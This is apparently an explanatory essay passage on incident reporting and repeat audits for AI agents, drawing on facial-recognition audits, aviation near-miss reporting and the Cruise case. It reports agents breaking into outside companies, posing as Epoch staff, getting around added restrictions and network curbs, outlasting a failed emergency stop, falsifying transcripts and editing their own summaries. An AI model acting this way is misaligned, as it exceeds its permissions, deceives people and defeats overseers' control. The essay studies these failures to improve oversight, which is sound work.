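Overall error rates also fell for all three named companies, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos had overall error rates of 8.7% and 6.6%.

The audit likely contributed, because all three companies it named released new versions within seven months of publication. But the size of its effect is unknown. Nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos, which the audit didn't name, on these photographs the first time. They may have improved just as much from a worse starting point, so we can't separate the audit's effect from progress the whole industry would have made anyway. Buolamwini and Gebru also didn't choose the companies at random.

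The companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors would use, so the repeat audit shows improvement on this benchmark, but not necessarily for everyone whose face the software analyses. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), by Patrick Grother and colleagues at NIST, reports a much larger test of a different function, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Many of the 189 algorithms tested had false match rates that differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100, so large disparities remained in a closely related use of the technology.

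The audit had several advantages that audits of agents often lack. Anyone could send the products a photograph, the correct answer was clear, and the same photographs worked a year later. An outsider could repeat a test of the £200 limit in much the same way, but the agent's approvals are harder to observe, and the agent might recognise claims it has seen before. A good repeat audit would therefore include some old cases for comparison and some new, unpublished ones. It should also measure a few operators that it doesn't name in the first round.

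### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions for Dulles airport near Washington and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake about six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to pass on safety warnings. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA analysts remove names, look for hazards and alert whoever can fix them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

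The number of crashes the system has prevented is hard to estimate, because radar, cockpit warnings and training improved over the same decades. The FAA says its joint programme with airlines and manufacturers helped cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008, but that programme relied heavily on accident investigations as well as voluntary reports. There is stronger evidence that confidential reporting reveals hazards than that it reduces deaths by any particular amount.

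Confidential reporting could work for the people around an agent. The employee who finds her key on a refund she never saw may fear her manager will blame her, so it would help if she could report it to someone outside the shop. OpenAI has introduced a limited internal version, described in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Any employee can flag misaligned behaviour for investigation and ask for public disclosure, but technical staff decide whether to publish. Unlike NASA, they work for the company whose failures they are judging.

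An agent is a less promising source of reports about itself than a pilot is. Pilots usually know when they have had a near miss, and their own lives are at stake. An agent may not recognise its mistake, and some of OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

In June 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Companies initially had one day to report the most serious crashes. Unlike confidential aviation reports, these reports are compulsory, and much of the information in them is public.

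On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, stopped, and tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not shown it video of the dragging at their first meeting, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video but had connection problems. The firm blamed poor leadership and judgement, and did not find that staff meant to deceive.

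The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the chief executive resigned the following month. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports and separately accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Cruise also recalled 950 vehicles to correct how the software responded after a collision. It estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a few thousand miles without such a crash would be almost no evidence that the update worked, so Cruise also needed to test it in simulated collisions.

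The case supports mandatory reporting but shows that a deadline is not enough. Cruise reported promptly but omitted the most important fact. Regulators discovered the omission because more than one agency had received an account and the agencies talked to each other. Similarly, after an incident involving an AI agent, an investigator could get the agent's transcripts from the developer and server logs from the affected party.

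### Agents that companies can copy and update

Unlike a pilot's mistake, an agent's fault can exist in thousands of copies. If 1,000 shops each handle 50,000 requests a month with a rented model that mishandles one request in 10,000, together they will mishandle about 5,000 a month. A correction to the model can reach every shop overnight, whereas an airline has to retrain its pilots one by one. An early report from one shop is therefore especially valuable if the developer can correct every copy.

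A fast update could fix the refund fault but introduce a different one everywhere at once. The developer should first release the update to a small share of the shops and run the old tests alongside new ones. The developer also needs to keep the old version to tell whether a change in results came from the model or the test cases.

Some copies of a model may never receive a correction. If the developer has released the model's weights, operators can run it on their own machines and ignore later versions. Matias and Zhang point out that developers of such models also have trouble observing incidents, so they may not know what needs correcting.

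### One disclosure leads to another

The first effect of OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July 2026 was more disclosures. In *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, thezvi describes how Anthropic then checked its own cybersecurity evaluations and found that a miscommunication had given its models open internet access they were not supposed to have. thezvi puts the number of runs at 141,006 and says models broke into real companies in three cases. In one, the model identified what was happening and stopped.

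Anthropic missed a case in its first search. According to the Israeli news site ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, the company disclosed in September that an early version of Claude had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic discovered this only in August.

Google followed in September. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies during testing, and that Google had until then been one of the few laboratories that had not disclosed such an incident. Organisations that might have been affected also investigated. Willison quotes a statement from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that it had investigated its sites and found unauthorised edits by OpenAI agents.

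Outsiders also found earlier warning signs at Hugging Face. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes evidence found by Jonas Wiedermann-Möller that agents had compromised two user accounts and begun probing Hugging Face's servers by 13 May. There was no sign that this probing led to a breach, but he thinks catching it could have prevented the July attack. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity went beyond what OpenAI had described.

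These searches are progress, because a company can't correct a failure it hasn't found. They also make the summer of 2026 look worse than the months before it, even though some of the failures disclosed that summer happened in the spring or earlier. A chart of incidents should show both when each one happened and when it became public.

### Two accounts from Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

In October 2026, AI agents run by Trajectory Labs, which tests how AI models behave, targeted Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes AI benchmarks. Neely (2026) notes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that both organisations published accounts of the incident on the same day in November, and that no law required either to do so.

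Trajectory had asked agents to get the official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, one of Epoch's mathematics benchmarks, and had repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* gives the sequence of events. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website. Epoch noticed the traffic and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, Epoch received 487 messages, some from agents posing as real Epoch employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory found the activity by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

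The two organisations agreed to move the tests to a local copy of the website. On 23 October, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site. Trajectory added restrictions, and agents got around those too. From 26 October, Epoch consented to more tests in which the agents had internet access, and the agents sent more than 65,000 further requests to the decoy. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data.

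Two accounts are better evidence than one because each organisation saw something different. Epoch could count the requests that reached its site, and Trajectory could read what the agents had been trying to do. Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch had not independently verified this, so readers still have to rely on Trajectory for that detail.

The attempted corrections are also well documented. The first, the local copy, lasted three days at most, which the organisations discovered because they kept testing and watching. But agents had also started exchanging messages through a shared store of software packages, much as OpenAI's agents had done in behaviour that OpenAI had reported publicly two months earlier. Publishing a lesson evidently does not protect other organisations unless somebody turns it into a check that they run before starting their agents.

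Trajectory admitted its failures, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators get informed consent before a test, monitor the test while it runs and report fully afterwards. These are sensible minimum standards, although evaluators would need consent from every organisation the agents could realistically reach.

Neely thinks the two organisations behaved well largely because each knew the other would publish. That seems plausible here, but the same pressure would not have worked for the Medicare portal, since the Australian agency did not know about the breach until OpenAI told it. He also argues that the reports did more in a fortnight to set evaluation standards than any bill before a parliament. That is not yet clear, because neither report shows that other evaluators have adopted the standards.

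### A new failure after new safeguards

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised tighter restrictions on internet access, more isolated test environments, more monitoring of models' reasoning and faster escalation of incidents, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 20 September, an agent in a training run still got past a network restriction and queried an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models.

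ynet describes what is probably the same case, though it gives no date. The monitoring system detected the agent within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent carried on for more than two hours.

OpenAI appears to have learned something. In July, its monitoring flagged unusual activity only about six days after the main attack had ended. Detection within minutes is a large improvement, if the monitoring would do as well in other cases. The network restriction and the emergency stop both failed. The stop's failure is more worrying, because operators install it for occasions when everything else has failed. The shop could avoid a similar surprise by triggering its own emergency stop every month, at an unannounced time, and checking that payments cease.

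One recurrence gives little information about how often the safeguards fail. The agent may have been one of a handful that tried to reach the internet, or one of thousands, with the new restrictions blocking the rest. To judge the safeguards, outsiders would need to know how many agents tried, how many were blocked and how many comparable runs took place before and after the change. They would also need independent access, because METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's planned corrections.

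### What a rise in reports means

Reports can rise because agents behave worse, because people use them more, or because operators detect or disclose more of the breaches. The expected number of reports is:

reports = requests × breach rate × share detected × share reported

Suppose the refund shop reports everything it detects. It makes 10 reports in March and 30 in June. The invented figures below show three ways this could happen.

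| Situation | Requests | Breaches | Share detected | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 50,000 | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| June, with better detection | 50,000 | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| June, with more use | 150,000 | 150 | 20% | 30 |
| June, with worse behaviour | 50,000 | 150 | 20% | 30 |

Dividing reports by requests shows whether increased use explains the rise, because the rate would then stay at 10 reports per 50,000 requests. It can't distinguish better detection from worse behaviour. To do that, the shop could insert 100 artificial breaches into the records its monitors read. If the monitors caught about 20 in March and about 60 in June, better detection explains the rise. The shop could also check for worse behaviour by running the same new test cases on the March and June versions of the agent, but this requires many cases when breaches are rare. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing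 a breach rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the shop would need about 7,800 cases per version.

The right denominator for a failure rate depends on the failure. For the £200 limit, the number of requests works reasonably well, but the number of claims above £200 is better if their share of requests has changed. For an agent that works for days at a time, hours of activity or the number of tool calls may be more informative than the number of tasks. For break-ins during tests, the denominator should be the number of runs in which the agent could reach the internet.

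Even proper rates may not be comparable. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, a rate nearly 4,000 times as high. That ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous AISI's agents were, because the two reviews used different methods. AISI gave agents one hard challenge with internet access and counted a wider range of actions, while Anthropic reviewed many kinds of run and missed at least one break-in in its first search.

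Public incident counts also partly measure publicity. The AI Incident Database attaches 16 reports to one case, that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Irregular. The OECD's monitor classifies news articles automatically, and its entry *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) carries an AI-generated summary. Such collections are useful for finding cases, but a month with few entries could mean either that agents behaved well or that journalists were covering other stories.

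The disclosed cases are also a small selection. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had bypassed monitors or guardrails, mostly in unpublished internal tests and with no known tangible harm. In its September announcement, OpenAI described six cases and warned that they do not show how often such behaviour occurs. According to ITPro, one of the six covered 27 instances of a model editing the summaries it used to continue its work, so it is unclear what counts as one case. Publishing the total number of flagged runs, the number that people reviewed and the number they confirmed would make future examples much easier to interpret.

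### Whether users rely on an agent after an error

A safer agent helps people only if they use it where its use is justified. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. One task was to predict how well business students would perform. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

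A shop may still have good reason to report its agent's mistakes, because a customer who avoids the agent after an honest report may be better off than one who relies on it for a claim it can't handle. The experiments also involved forecasts that were bound to be imperfect. An unapproved refund breaks an explicit promise, so it is reasonable to react more strongly to it.

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, gave students an automated aid for spotting a camouflaged soldier in photographs. Students who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was reliable, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation made them trust and rely on the aid more, even when that was unwarranted.

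Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach found in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) that a model's stated accuracy affected how much people trusted it. The effect shrank once people had seen how accurate the model was in practice. Most customers of a refund agent make only one or two claims, so they rarely see how accurate it is and are likely to depend heavily on whatever the shop publishes.

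None of these studies involved agents that act on someone's behalf for hours, so they are only a rough guide. Still, Dzindolet's result suggests that if the shop's incident report explains convincingly how its agent came to use the employee's key, customers may trust the agent more whether or not the shop has fixed the problem. The report should therefore include the results of the repeat tests, with the number of cases and the version tested, or state that the shop hasn't run them yet.
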